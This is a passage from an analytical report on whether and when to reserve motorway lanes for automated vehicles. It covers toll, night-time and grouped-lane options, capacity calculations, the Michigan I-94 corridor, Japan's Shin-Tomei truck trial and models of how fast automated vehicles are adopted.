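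Bus lanes have even more spare room, since a bus every two minutes is only 30 vehicles per hour. *Modeling and control of automated vehicle access* (2020) proposes letting automated vehicles use bus rapid transit lanes because building new lanes for them in cities is not cost-effective while such vehicles are few. Access needs to be limited, or the cars would delay the buses, each of which may carry more people than a dozen cars. A bus at a stop also holds up everything behind it unless there is room to pass, so sharing is most plausible on long stretches with few stops. On a street with two lanes each way, sharing the bus lane at least takes no further lane from other drivers.

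### A lane that others can pay to use

When there are too few automated vehicles to fill a lane, the operator can let human drivers use it for a toll. Liu and Song proposed this in 2019, with automated vehicles travelling free. *Optimal toll design problems under mixed traffic flow*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, examines how high the toll should be. In principle, the operator charges little at first, when the lane is nearly empty, and raises the toll as automated vehicles take up the space. Eventually the toll is so high that no human driver pays it, and the lane becomes a dedicated lane without anyone having to set a date for closing it to human drivers.

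The toll has to rise quickly because a human driver who enters a platoon takes up three times as much lane time as an automated vehicle would. A lane in which half the vehicles are human-driven carries little more traffic than an ordinary lane. A toll low enough to fill the lane early on would therefore eliminate most of the benefit of platoons, though few would form at that stage anyway.

Li, Brown and Horowitz (2021), in *A Highway Toll Lane Framework that Unites Autonomous Vehicles and High-occupancy Vehicles*, modelled a road with two lanes. One lane is free for everyone, and the other is free only for automated carpools, though anyone else may pay to enter it. Drivers choose whichever lane is better for them, given its travel time and toll.

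Under their model, a carpool with a human driver should have priority over an automated car with one person if *n* is greater than 1/*μ*, where *n* is the number of people in the carpool and *μ* is the lane space an automated car takes up relative to a human-driven one. This is because automated cars carrying one person each would move 1/*μ* people in the space the carpool uses to move *n*. With headways of 0.9 seconds for automated cars and 1.8 for human-driven ones, 1/*μ* is 2, so a carpool of two and an automated car with one person should have equal priority, and a carpool of three should come before either. With the Texas planners' headways of 1.1 and 1.5 seconds, 1/*μ* is about 1.4, so every carpool should come first. An automated car with one person should have priority over a car with five only under very optimistic assumptions, such as Hussain and colleagues' headway of 0.3 seconds.

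A single toll does not guarantee the lowest total delay. In the model, the same toll can attract different mixtures of vehicles, and some mixtures cause more delay than others. Li, Brown and Horowitz suggest charging each type of vehicle a different toll.

On a two-lane road, a toll lane avoids one of the worst effects of a dedicated lane, because a driver stuck behind a lorry can pay to get past. Drivers who cannot or will not pay still have only one lane.

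### A lane reserved for part of the day

Many managed lanes already change their rules by time of day. On Interstate 66, the right shoulder was open to westbound traffic from 2 to 8 pm, with overhead signals showing a green arrow or a red cross, and the carpool rule applied only at peak times. An authority could use the same signals to reserve a lane for automated vehicles at night. Japan has run a night-time priority lane for automated trucks on one motorway.

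Reserving a lane at night cannot ease congestion, but it can give trucks a predictable lane for long trips. However, cameras detect lane markings less well in the dark, especially on wet roads. Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues recommend that authorities consider closing a narrow automated lane at night.

Reversible lanes take space from the direction with less traffic. During the morning rush on Interstate 15, southbound traffic was 2,500 to 3,500 vehicles per hour and northbound traffic only 700 to 800, so one northbound lane would have been enough. This is possible even on a motorway with two lanes in each direction, where the busy side would have three lanes, one of them reserved for automated vehicles, and the quiet side would have one.

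If a road with two lanes each way lends one lane from its quiet side to automated vehicles going the other way, the quiet side can carry at most 2,000 vehicles per hour. If the busy side needs its two ordinary lanes at full capacity, this works only when traffic is at least twice as heavy in that direction as in the other. Drivers on the quiet side could not overtake, and one broken-down car would close their side. A road with four lanes each way could lend one and still have three. The operator also needs a movable barrier, or some other way to keep oncoming traffic apart, and a continuous paved surface where many motorways have a grass median.

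### A separate track

Japan's transport ministry plans to keep automated freight off the existing lanes. An expert panel's interim report in July 2024 proposed tracks in expressway medians, on shoulders or underground, where driverless carts would move small parcels around the clock. The tracks would link warehouses, ports, airports and rail freight stations, with space to store parcels until their delivery time, according to DECN's *Japan to Pilot Autonomous Logistics Lanes on Highways by 2027* (2024). The ministry was looking for ways to fund them privately.

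Tuoitre News' *Japan to test autoflow roads for self-driving freight vehicles* (2025) reported that the ministry was by then calling them "autoflow roads" and expected vehicles to travel at 70 to 80 km/h, about the speed of ordinary trucks. The ministry scheduled tests of track width and safety at a research institute from November 2025 to February 2026. A trial is to follow by fiscal 2027 on a section of the Shin-Tomei Expressway not yet open to traffic. The first working sections, between Tokyo and Osaka, are due in the mid-2030s.

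The ministry forecasts that a shortage of drivers will leave Japan unable to move about 940 million tonnes of freight in fiscal 2030. Officials expect the new roads to cover 8% to 22% of that, although the roads would open several years later. Moving even the low end of that range, 75 million tonnes a year, on a single route in one-tonne carts would require a cart to pass every 0.8 seconds in each direction, day and night. Either the vehicles will be much larger than parcel carts or the freight will be spread over several routes.

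A separate track takes no lane from anyone, and it doesn't become harder to fit when a road has fewer lanes. A two-lane motorway in the countryside may have a wider median than an eight-lane urban one. However, a track on the shoulder removes the space where broken-down cars can stop, and a track in the median has to get past every bridge pier. A freight track might take some trucks off the motorway, but it wouldn't serve people in automated cars. A track wide and strong enough for cars would amount to widening the road, an option that Michigan's planners considered and rejected.

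### Grouping without a reserved lane

The last option is to reserve no lane and ask automated vehicles to gather in one that stays open to everyone. A study that Xiao and colleagues cite found this best for capacity when few vehicles are automated.

The arithmetic for a two-lane road supports it. Suppose that all the automated vehicles drive in the left lane and that human drivers fill whatever room is left in both. Let *p* be the AV share on the whole road and *q* the share in the left lane. The right lane carries 2,000 vehicles per hour and the left lane 2,000 / (1 − 0.5*q*²). All the automated vehicles are in the left lane, so *q* times the flow there equals *p* times the total flow, which gives

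*q* = *p*(2 − 0.5*q*²)

Solving this for each AV share gives the road's capacity:

| AV share | Both lanes mixed | One lane reserved | Grouped in an open lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,020 | 2,220 | 4,040 |
| 20% | 4,080 | 2,500 | 4,160 |
| 30% | 4,190 | 2,860 | 4,360 |
| 40% | 4,350 | 3,330 | 4,650 |
| 50% | 4,570 | 4,000 | 5,040 |
| 60% | 4,880 | 5,000 | 5,560 |

Grouping automated vehicles in an open lane is never worse than ordinary mixed traffic, so it has no break-even share. When 30% of vehicles are automated, grouping adds about 170 vehicles per hour, whereas reserving the lane would cut about 1,330. At a share of two thirds, automated vehicles fill the left lane on their own, and a grouped lane works the same way as a reserved one. An authority that started with grouping would lose no throughput by waiting until then to reserve the lane.

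The gain at low shares is very small and would probably be smaller in practice. Xiao and colleagues object that human drivers in the lane split platoons. The formula allows for the longer headways this causes, but not for the braking each time someone cuts in. Lane changes to reach the left lane also reduce capacity, as they do with a reserved lane. The scheme works only if automated vehicles keep left, perhaps through a default setting in their software, because a sign asking them to do so gives their owners no reason to comply.

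Grouping also gives up most of the safety advantage of separation. People could still cut in close in front of an automated car, and platoons would have human drivers ahead of and behind them. On a two-lane road that may be an acceptable trade-off, because nobody gets stuck in a single lane behind a lorry.

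## What have real projects done?

Road authorities have begun to test lanes for automated vehicles on motorways with ordinary traffic. The best-documented projects are on Interstate 94 between Detroit and Ann Arbor, Michigan, and on the Shin-Tomei Expressway in Japan. Neither project has yet kept human drivers out of a lane in busy traffic.

| Project | Lane | When may ordinary vehicles use it? |
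|---|---|---|
| Interstate 94, pilot | Left of three, westbound only, 3 miles (4.8 km) | Whenever no test is running |
| Interstate 94, planned corridor | Left lane, both directions, 39 miles (63 km) | At all times at first, perhaps never later |
| Shin-Tomei Expressway | Left of three, both directions, about 100 km | At all times, but test trucks have priority on weekday nights |

### The pilot on Interstate 94

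In 2020 the Michigan Department of Transportation (MDOT) chose Cavnue, a company that equips roads with sensors and radio links, to plan a corridor for connected and automated vehicles. Axios' *First look* (2024) describes Cavnue as a subsidiary of Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, which it links to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Early on, planners also considered Michigan Avenue, an ordinary main road, and prioritized connected buses and shuttles over private cars.

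Cavnue paid for and built a pilot lane on westbound I-94 between Belleville Road and Rawsonville Road. According to the Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project*, poles in the median carry radars, other sensors and radio equipment, and flexible posts separate the pilot lane, on the left, from the middle lane. Fox 2 Detroit's *Mile-long stretch of I-94 dubbed 'world's most sophisticated highway' to reopen* reported that drivers in the lane would be unable to reach the nearby rest area or the Belleville Road exit.

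Cavnue and its partners run the tests outside rush hours. During a test, signs mark the lane as closed, and at other times any vehicle may use it, according to the Michigan Department of Transportation's *CAV corridor pilot update* (2024).

Michigan Public (2024) reported that the pilot lane would work with cars that have Level 2 systems. At first, however, the roadside equipment sent its data on traffic, weather, potholes and obstacles only to MDOT, and Axios described sending messages to vehicles as a longer-term aim. Without those messages, a car in the pilot lane has much the same information as in any other lane, apart from clearer markings, so the early pilot mainly tested roadside sensors.

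In July 2026, MDOT's project page still listed December 2025 as the pilot's expected end and included no results. Cavnue (2024) said the pilot would run for two years from July 2024, while Roads & Bridges' *Michigan DOT Initiates Smart Highway Pilot Testing* (2024) reported that tests would take three to five years.

### Why MDOT chose an existing lane

The full I-94 corridor would run from Ann Arbor-Saline Road in Ann Arbor to the Lodge Freeway in Detroit and convert the left lane in both directions. The Michigan Department of Transportation rejected three alternatives, for reasons given in its online presentation, *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor*. Using the right lane would have conflicted with traffic at every ramp. Running vehicles on the inside shoulder, or adding a lane in each direction, would have needed more land than the state has along parts of the road. The department's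 *Frequently asked questions* also cites doubts about operational and technical feasibility.

The lack of land matters most at the western end of the corridor, because converting a lane there would do the most harm. Interstate 94 has only two lanes each way for about four miles (6 km) between Ann Arbor-Saline Road and the US-23 interchange. The Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 operations study from Ann Arbor-Saline Rd to US-23* identifies critical operational needs on this stretch. There is little room for a third lane, which would probably require lanes and shoulders narrower than current standards.

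Trucks would stay in the rightmost general-purpose lane, as Michigan's vehicle code requires. Once the left lane was reserved, cars on the two-lane stretch would have to share the right lane with them. Posts between the lanes could cause problems there even while the left lane was open to everyone, because a driver behind a slow vehicle in either lane would have to wait for the next opening to pass.

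MDOT plans to start with the 26 miles (42 km) between US-23 and Oakwood Boulevard, which begin where the freeway widens to three lanes each way. This postpones the problem of the two-lane stretch, but the federal approval covers the whole corridor.

MDOT has promised an opening in the line of posts between every on-ramp and off-ramp. Each would be at least 2,000 feet (610 metres) long, which is longer than the quarter-mile openings that had the most collisions in California's carpool lanes. But under the Dutch advice about disturbed traffic, an opening of this length fits only where the ramps are about 2.5 km apart.

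### When would the lane become exclusive?

Every vehicle could use the lane at first. MDOT says it may restrict the lane to connected and automated vehicles once their use exceeds a threshold, which it will set after modelling traffic and revenue.

Keeping the lane open to all traffic at first avoids the worst capacity losses. By the calculation for a three-lane road, reserving a lane when 10% of vehicles are automated would cut capacity by about a quarter. However, the lane does nothing for platoons until it is reserved.

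MDOT's threshold is based on use of the lane, which could lead MDOT to reserve it too early. Suppose that each of three lanes carries a third of the traffic and that half the vehicles in the left lane are automated. If automated vehicles are spread evenly across the lanes, they make up half of all traffic, well above the break-even share of 38%. If they are all in the left lane, they make up only 17%, and reserving the lane would push many human drivers into two lanes that are already busy. Drivers of automated vehicles will probably prefer the left lane because it has the equipment.

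A single threshold for the whole corridor would also cause problems. With the headways used in the earlier calculation, reserving the lane at an AV share of 40% would raise capacity by about 2% where there are three lanes but cut it by about 23% where there are two.

MDOT has also defined connected and automated vehicles loosely, as vehicles that send or receive information and automate the driving task. A car with ordinary adaptive cruise control and an internet connection might qualify, although studies of real drivers have found longer headways when adaptive cruise control is on. If MDOT counted such cars, it would reach any threshold sooner, but a lane filled with them could carry less traffic than it does now.

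### The law behind the lane

The Michigan law that permits the project began as Senate Bill 706 in 2021 and took effect in July 2022. It lets MDOT designate a road or lane for automated vehicles, decide which vehicles may use it, charge a fee, and hire a company to build and run the system. The law overrides conflicting local ordinances. Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicle Roadway System* (2022), an analysis by nonpartisan Senate staff, describes these powers and the arguments for and against them.

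Supporters cited the 1,083 deaths in Michigan crashes in 2020 and a state safety campaign's estimate that driver behaviour plays a part in nearly 90% of fatal crashes. That estimate, like the similar national figure, is only a weak reason for a separate lane. Their other arguments fit the project better. They expected the corridor to open with connected buses, which would help people who cannot drive or afford a car, and thought companies would hesitate to invest without a legal framework.

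The House of Representatives passed the bill by 59 votes to 46. According to *2021 Senate Bill 706*, a record of the vote, Republicans supported it by 38 to 19 and Democrats opposed it by 27 to 21. State Senator Jeff Irwin, who voted against it, told Current, an Ann Arbor magazine, that the bill was neither clear nor controlled. He saw promise in platoons but could not see what Cavnue was trying to test. He also objected to the state setting aside part of a multibillion-dollar public road for private use without first showing how the public would benefit.

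This objection has merit because the law leaves the main decision to MDOT. Legislators did not specify an AV share, a level of automation or a minimum number of lanes, so MDOT could reserve a lane on a two-lane road without returning to the legislature.

The law also states that the company running the system is not the operator of the vehicles on it. Opponents argued that this would leave people injured on the road without a claim against the company. They said a road that manages the speed and spacing of every vehicle is in effect driving them. This argument does not apply to the pilot, because its equipment observes the road and at most gives advice. It would matter if the lane ever coordinated platoons, or if a vehicle braked because of a false warning. When vehicles follow closely, there is little time to correct such an error.

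Cameras and fines would keep other vehicles out. A sworn statement by a police officer or an MDOT agent, based on data from the roadside system, would count as evidence of a violation, and the state could mail the citation to the registered owner. The owner would be presumed to have been driving but could rebut that presumption. Identifying data about vehicles that broke no rule would have to be destroyed within ten days. Fines might deter regular offenders, but they would arrive after the platoon had been forced to brake.

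### Money, tolls and opposition

Cavnue has paid for the concept design, the permits and the environmental study, and MDOT says it has contributed only staff time. In December 2024 the two agreed on a term sheet under which Cavnue would also fund, build and operate the full corridor in phases. Cavnue (2025) describes a planned 50-year concession agreement.

The size of the investment is unclear. Current reported that Ford and Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners had already provided $130 million, while Cavnue's chief executive, Tyler Duvall, spoke in December 2024 of "tens of millions" in private investment as the project advanced. The larger figure may include money for Cavnue's work elsewhere.

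Cavnue would presumably recover its money through user fees, but its right to charge them is uncertain. The House Fiscal Agency's *Automated Vehicle Roadway Systems* (2022) concluded that the new law did not appear sufficient to authorize fees, because the 1964 act that sets out MDOT's powers does not mention fees or tolls. Charging on an interstate would also require federal approval. According to the Senate staff's analysis, an agreement with a company must let it set and collect fees, but according to the House agency's, MDOT may choose whether to allow this.

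A spokesperson quoted by Cities Today compared the fee to a cinema ticket. The comparison is weak because drivers on Interstate 94 already use this lane without paying a fee.

MDOT's descriptions of the fee vary. It says in its FAQ that drivers who choose the lane might pay through electronic tolling. In its presentation, it says the fee would be optional and apply to drivers of connected and automated vehicles who want all the benefits of the corridor. If only those drivers paid, the company would earn little while everyone else could use the lane for free. The company would then have a financial reason to want the lane restricted early, perhaps before the traffic justified it. A threshold based partly on revenue could reflect that interest.

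The 50-year term adds to this pressure. Planners in Texas expect connected and automated vehicles to become common there only after 2050. If the same is true in Michigan, nearly half of an agreement signed now would pass before the lane had enough of the vehicles it was built for.

MDOT held public hearings on its environmental assessment on 2 December 2024. Meerschaert (2024), in *MDOT officials present potential environmental impacts of proposed CAV corridor project*, reported that the expected impact was minimal because all the work would stay on the existing freeway. This is a good reason to expect little harm to wetlands or neighbouring houses, but the project could still affect drivers who lose a lane, and residents of nearby streets if traffic moves there, as it did in the Singapore simulation. The assessment covered traffic and diversion.

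In *MDOT seeks feedback about pilot program for self-driving cars*, Michele Mueller, who manages the project for MDOT, told Epperson that the corridor would improve safety and reduce congestion because automated cars react faster than people. Epperson noted that recent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety casts doubt on this for connected vehicles. The slow reactions of production cars with adaptive cruise control in the Swedish track tests also make Mueller's claim doubtful. Such cars may be on the road for many years before vehicles with faster systems outnumber them.

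On 23 April 2025 the federal government found that the corridor would have no significant impact on the environment, which let the project proceed without a longer environmental study. The finding did not set the threshold or approve a toll. The Federal Highway Administration's *Notice of Final Federal Agency Actions on Proposed Highway Project in Michigan* (2025) gave opponents until 29 September to sue.

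Four weeks after the approval, the commissioners of Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor, voted unanimously to oppose both the corridor and toll lanes on any highway in the county. *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor* (TTNews) quotes the resolution's concern that fees could disproportionately affect low-income and marginalised communities. Michigan has no state-run toll roads, and the commissioners considered a toll on Interstate 94 a significant change of policy. Commissioner Yousef Rabhi said people did not want to give up a lane for a "bougie" technology out of reach of the average person (Meerschaert, 2025, *Washtenaw County Commissioners oppose I-94 CAV project*).

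MDOT replied that it had held extensive consultations and had no record of the board's opposition from the comment period. The resolution cannot stop the project because the state controls the freeway, but the commissioners represent the county with the two-lane stretch, where their constituents would lose half the road if the lane became exclusive. MDOT has since moved the corridor from study to project status, according to its *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Environmental Assessment*.

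### A night-time lane on the Shin-Tomei Expressway

Japan's government wants driverless trucks because it expects a shortage of truck drivers. On 3 March 2025 it began a trial on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, between the Surugawan-Numazu and Hamamatsu service areas in Shizuoka Prefecture. The trucks drive on the ordinary carriageway, and the aim is Level 4 operation. The trial is separate from the planned freight tracks, or "autoflow roads".

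On Japan's Shin-Tomei Expressway, the road authority gives test trucks priority in the left lane from 10 pm to 5 am on weekdays. *新東名高速道路における自動運転トラックの実証実験を開始* (2025), the announcement by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), says that test vehicles carry markings at the front and back, and that electronic signs alert drivers to the automated driving experiment in the left lane. Other vehicles may still use the lane, but the ministry asks their drivers not to obstruct an approaching test truck. The Japan Times reported that the trial would last about a year.

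The ministry probably chose the road and hours to disturb other traffic as little as possible. Its map shows that the Shin-Tomei and its western continuation, the Shin-Meishin, have three lanes each way in some parts and two in others. The trial is on a three-lane stretch, where drivers who prefer not to follow a test truck have two other lanes. On a two-lane stretch they would have only the overtaking lane. The priority rule does not apply at weekends, on public holidays or during busy periods such as New Year and the Obon holiday in August, which also suggests the ministry wanted light traffic.

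Night hours also suit long-distance freight, but they limit when trucks can enter. At 80 km/h, the 100 km take an hour and a quarter, so a truck has to enter by 3:45 am to finish before the priority ends. The stretch covers about a fifth of the distance between Tokyo and Osaka, so a truck driving between the two cities would still travel most of the way without priority.

The authorities made one change for human truck drivers, suspending a rule that assigns large trucks to particular lanes while the priority lane is in operation. This should let human-driven trucks move out of the way of a test truck, though it would also put more heavy vehicles in the other lanes.

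Traffic in Japan keeps left, so the priority lane is the one beside the ramps. MDOT rejected the equivalent lane in Michigan because of conflicts with vehicles joining and leaving the road. Japan's choice makes more sense at night, when fewer vehicles join the motorway and cut across the trucks' path.

The ministry is addressing the ramp problem by sending trucks information about nearby traffic. When a truck is about to join the motorway, a laser scanner measures the position and speed of vehicles already there. Roadside equipment sends this information to the truck by radio, so that it can adjust its speed and aim for a gap. When a truck is already on the motorway, sensors detect a vehicle about to join, and a warning lets the truck slow down gently. Electronic signs alert human drivers in both cases. Because the system can only identify existing gaps, it will probably help much less in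 dense traffic.

Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Start of Demonstrations for Self-driving Trucks on the New Tomei Expressway* (2025) lists four things that the trial is meant to check:

- whether trucks can travel safely and smoothly in the priority lane
- whether they can park and start by themselves
- whether they receive advance information, for example about road works
- whether they receive the information that helps them merge

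Automatic parking and starting matter because drivers could hand trucks over to the automated system, and take them back, at service areas. Advance messages about road works might have kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes in California. For now, the ministry is checking whether the trucks receive the messages, but acting on them correctly is harder.

None of the four checks measures how much traffic the lane carries. Because ordinary vehicles also use the lane, an automated truck won't always have another automated vehicle in front of it, so the trial could not show the benefit of short headways even if the trucks had the equipment for them. But researchers can use a shared lane to study how automated trucks behave among human drivers without leaving a reserved lane empty.

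### Automated buses without a reserved lane

In September 2026 the French motorway operator VINCI Autoroutes announced a test of automated electric shuttles on the A10, south-west of Paris. The vehicles, made by Milla, carry about a dozen passengers at up to 90 km/h between Longvilliers, Briis-sous-Forges and Massy-Palaiseau station, a trip of about 30 minutes. An operator is on board during the test, and VINCI plans to supervise the shuttles remotely later.

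VINCI Autoroutes' *Navette autonome sur autoroute* describes a link between the shuttles and the motorway's own systems, which helps the shuttles anticipate traffic and deal with toll plazas and slip roads. It does not mention a reserved lane. The operator wants to give commuters a more frequent service, which is much the same aim as MDOT's plan for buses. If the shuttles do well in mixed traffic, that will weaken the argument that automated buses need their own lane, at least at 90 km/h and with someone on board. A reserved lane could still help them get past a traffic jam, but so could an ordinary bus lane.

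### What the projects have left unmeasured

All of these projects have main purposes other than relieving congestion. Michigan wants to attract a new industry and improve safety as well as traffic, Japan wants to move freight with fewer drivers, and VINCI wants people to leave their cars at home. All three rely on roadside equipment that sends or could send information to vehicles, and this equipment can serve any lane. MDOT expects the early benefits for human drivers to come largely from cameras and sensors that quickly detect a crash or a stalled car, which would work just as well on a road with no special lane.

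Measuring the capacity of a dedicated lane would take far more automated vehicles than any of these tests could easily provide. A full lane carrying 4,000 vehicles per hour at 100 km/h holds 40 vehicles per kilometre, so the 3-mile pilot lane in Michigan would need about 190 at once, with more arriving every second. A single platoon of ten would be much easier to arrange and could show what headway the cars hold at motorway speed, but it would reveal little about how vehicles join and leave a full lane.

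The tests also take place when losing a lane does the least harm. Michigan closes its pilot lane on Interstate 94 outside rush hours, and Japan gives its trucks priority at night. Neither test can show how long the queues would be in the remaining lanes during rush hour.

Crashes are too rare to measure in a short test. At the peak-hour collision rate of California's limited-access carpool lanes, the pilot lane would have one collision per 230,000 trips. Test vehicles making 100 trips a day would need more than six years to make that many trips.

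Crash records from the ordinary drivers who use the pilot lane between tests could show much sooner whether the posts themselves are dangerous, though not whether automation makes the lane safer. If 10,000 of these drivers used the lane each day, the same rate would give about 16 collisions a year. Comparing a year or two of records with those from the years before the posts went up could reveal a doubling of crashes, but not a 10% change.

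Driving-simulator studies found that people follow more closely when platoons pass them in the next lane. MDOT could also test whether this happens on a real road. If the radars on the median poles cover the middle lane, they could record headways there with and without test vehicles alongside. The test would need only one platoon and some ordinary traffic.

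## When is a dedicated lane worth its cost, and who pays for it?

Neither Michigan nor Japan has yet had to decide when to close a lane to human drivers. The timing matters because a reserved lane helps traffic only during part of the shift to automated vehicles. On a three-lane road, with the headways used so far, reserving a lane when 10% of vehicles are automated cuts capacity by about a quarter. Once nearly all vehicles are automated, the ordinary lanes carry almost as much as the reserved one, so reserving it adds little.

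### How many automated vehicles are on the road?

Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,871 driving systems, or about one for every 70,000 of the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the United States. Cars with Level 1 and Level 2 systems are far more common, but hardly any of them exchange the data with nearby cars that would let them follow closely. Today's AV share is therefore close to zero for a lane meant to add capacity.

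In the doctoral thesis *Design and Evaluation of Dedicated Lanes for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Razmi Rad (2023) also argues that traffic models should use the rate at which people use automation rather than the market penetration rate. If 40% of the cars on a three-lane road have a suitable system but only half of their drivers switch it on, a model based on the 40% share would predict that reserving a lane raises capacity by about 2%, when it would actually cut capacity by 18%.

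Forecasts of automated vehicle adoption differ widely. Planners at TxDOT expect substantial numbers of connected and automated vehicles only after 2050. Most academic planning models are more optimistic, largely because researchers choose the starting share and growth rate themselves. In *Infrastructure Adaptation Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen and Yin (2016) start with a 2% share and reach 26% after about ten years, but they chose most of their inputs for illustration, so this is not really a forecast.

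### How long would the lane be useful?

Chen and Yin use a standard equation for the spread of a new product. If *p* is the AV share this year and *g* the growth rate, next year's share is

*p* + *g* × *p* × (1 − *p* / 0.75)

The 0.75 means that at most 75% of drivers ever switch. Growth is fast at first and slows as the share approaches that ceiling. Their basic value for *g* is 0.3, or 30% a year. Combining this curve with the earlier capacity calculation for a three-lane road gives the change from reserving one lane, compared with leaving all three mixed:

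| Years after the share was 2% | AV share | Capacity, mandatory use | Capacity, optional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | −28% | −28% |
| 10 | 22% | −17% | −17% |
| 13 | 37% | −2% | −2% |
| 15 | 48% | +14% | +14% |
| 17 | 58% | −4% | +12% |
| 20 | 68% | −24% | +7% |
| 25 | 74% | −34% | +4% |

If automated vehicles must use the lane, it helps for a little over three years. If they may also use the other lanes, it keeps helping, but the gain shrinks to a few per cent. Slower adoption would make the useful period start later and last longer. If adoption grew by 10% a year, which is closer to what Texas expects, the lane would break even after nearly four decades, and mandatory use would then help for about ten years.

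Razmi Rad's thesis is about how to design these lanes, but one of its propositions gives their short useful life and the safety risks they can pose as reasons to reconsider whether they are necessary. Dutch doctoral candidates defend such propositions along with the thesis, so this is an opinion, not a measured result. Still, the arithmetic supports the point about useful life, and people in driving simulators followed the vehicle ahead more closely when driving beside platoons, which is one such safety risk.

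### Planning models

Chen and Yin tried to find the best dates for reserving lanes in South Florida. Their model of the road network covers 40 years and has 82 junctions and 44 places where an authority could convert lanes. For each year, they calculate drivers' routes, assuming that everyone takes the fastest one open to them. They use the difference in travel time between automated and human-driven vehicles to calculate how many people switch to automated vehicles by the following year. A search procedure tries different dates and places for new lanes until it finds no plan with a lower total cost of travel.

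Converting lanes gradually cut the total cost by 3.84% compared with doing nothing, while converting the same lanes all in the first year cut it by only 0.45%. Adoption was fastest under the all-at-once plan, but costs were much higher for the first four years because most people were still driving themselves. In the best plan found, the authority converted three lanes in the first two years and no more until the eighth, and yearly costs did not fall below those of doing nothing until the ninth year. The study therefore advises against reserving lanes widely before the AV share exceeds about 20%.

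Chen and Yin's model gives each reserved lane 2.5 times the capacity of an ordinary one, but it keeps the capacity of ordinary lanes fixed however many automated vehicles use them. With the headways used here, a mixed lane with 60% AVs carries 22% more traffic than a lane of human drivers. Leaving out this gain makes reserving no lanes look worse than it is, especially in later years. The model can therefore show the losses from reserving lanes too early, but it cannot show that reserving them late adds little benefit. It also applies one hour's traffic to every hour of the year, including nights, and leaves out construction costs.

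In *Lane Management in the Era of CAV Deployment*, a 2022 Purdue University report, Seilabi, Pourgholamali and colleagues applied a similar method to a small invented network over 16 years. They aimed to minimise the cost of carbon monoxide from traffic, and reserved lanes cut that cost by 21%. They assumed that all human-driven cars burn fuel and that automated ones emit nothing locally, so the cost falls whenever somebody switches to an automated car. They also assumed that the capacity of ordinary lanes stays constant.

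Their work is more useful for planning around an uncertain forecast. Their ordinary plan assumed that 75% of drivers would eventually switch, while their cautious plan prepared for the worst case among eventual shares from 60% to 80%. In simulations of many possible futures, the cautious plan did better when adoption fell well short of the forecast, and the ordinary plan did better when adoption roughly matched it. Forecasts of automated driving have often been too optimistic, so a road authority has good reason to prefer the cautious plan.

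Guhathakurta and Kumar (2019), in *When and Where are Dedicated Lanes Needed under Mixed Traffic*, handle ordinary lanes more realistically. They raise the AV share step by step and check at each step whether reserving any road in a network of 18 links would reduce total travel time. The share at which the first road qualifies is the critical one. In their model, the space an automated vehicle takes up, relative to a human-driven one, is

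*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × e^(−*ψf*)

where *f* is the AV share on that road, and *γ* and *ψ* set how far and how fast the space shrinks. An automated vehicle on its own takes as much room as any other car. As *f* rises, it takes less, so doing nothing also improves traffic over time. A road authority should insist on this feature in any model it uses to choose a date.

Building a new lane can help at AV shares where converting an existing one does harm, because it takes no space from human drivers. Wang, Kim and Rana (2022), in *Optimal Strategy for Autonomous-Vehicle-Dedicated Lane Deployment on Freeway*, found that newly built lanes could help a network while the AV share was below 55%, but that total travel time might rise once the share passed 65%. The authority also has to find the money and land for a new lane, and may have to open it to everyone later.

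### Would a reserved lane persuade people to buy?

The best argument for reserving a lane early is that it could attract buyers, whose vehicles would then fill it. In Chen and Yin's model, the yearly benefit of owning an automated vehicle, in dollars, is

*B* = 720 × (0.6*H* − 0.5*A*) − 1,000

*H* and *A* are the minutes a trip takes in a human-driven and an automated vehicle. A driver makes 720 trips a year, values time at 50 cents a minute and pays an extra $1,000 a year for the automated vehicle. The additional 10 cents a minute for human driving accounts for its greater danger.

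*B* rises by $360 a year for each minute cut from the automated vehicle's trip and by $432 for each minute added to the human driver's trip. An early reserved lane would therefore attract buyers partly by lengthening everyone else's trips, which is hard to defend as public policy.

The effect on adoption is also small. In the model, adoption grows 30% a year when *B* is $1,000, and each additional dollar multiplies that rate by e^0.00005. A lane that saves the owner five minutes on every trip adds $1,800 to *B*, which raises growth to about 33%. The model is therefore little evidence that lanes attract buyers. A subsidy of $1,800 a year would have the same effect in the model without delaying anyone.

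What people can do during the trip affects adoption much more than the capacity of the reserved lane does. When Chen and Yin lowered the value of time in an automated vehicle from 50 to 20 cents a minute, to reflect that passengers can work or rest, the AV share reached its ceiling in 12 years, half the time it took at 50 cents. Raising the capacity of a reserved lane from 1.5 to 3 times that of an ordinary lane hardly changed adoption.

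Seilabi and colleagues' Purdue report suggests that additional lanes may speed up the adoption of automated vehicles (AVs) without changing its eventual level much. When they fit more AV lanes into the same space by making each 8 feet (2.4 m) wide, the AV share in years five to eight was 43%, compared with 33% with lanes of the usual width. In the last four years, the shares were 64% and 62%.

The other argument for reserving a lane early is that automated vehicles are easier to run in a lane with clear markings and no one cutting in. This helps developers most while their systems are still limited, which is also when the lane is emptiest. Reserving the lane only at night, or opening it to others when no test is running, would provide much of this benefit and inconvenience other drivers far less.

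### Rush-hour commuters

A reserved lane can also change when people leave home. *Optimizing dedicated lanes and tolling schemes for connected and autonomous vehicles* (Seilabi, Pourgholamali and colleagues, 2024) models commuters who all pass through a bottleneck and want to arrive at work at the same time. Each chooses a departure time that minimises the total cost of queueing, arriving early or late, and paying any toll. Owners of automated vehicles can also choose their lane.

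Suppose 12,000 commuters have to pass a three-lane bottleneck that carries 6,000 human-driven vehicles per hour. Getting everyone through takes two hours. If the authority reserves one lane for automated vehicles when 10% of the commuters have them, those 1,200 vehicles could get through in 18 minutes, but the other 10,800 need 2.7 hours on the remaining two lanes. Some human drivers then have to leave home much earlier or arrive much later than before.

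In the 2024 model, the queue in the reserved lane is never longer than the one in the ordinary lanes, so owners of automated vehicles always have lower costs than other commuters. Owners also mind queuing less because they can do something else in the car, so without a toll they leave closer to the ideal time. This can make congestion considerably worse, particularly for human drivers.

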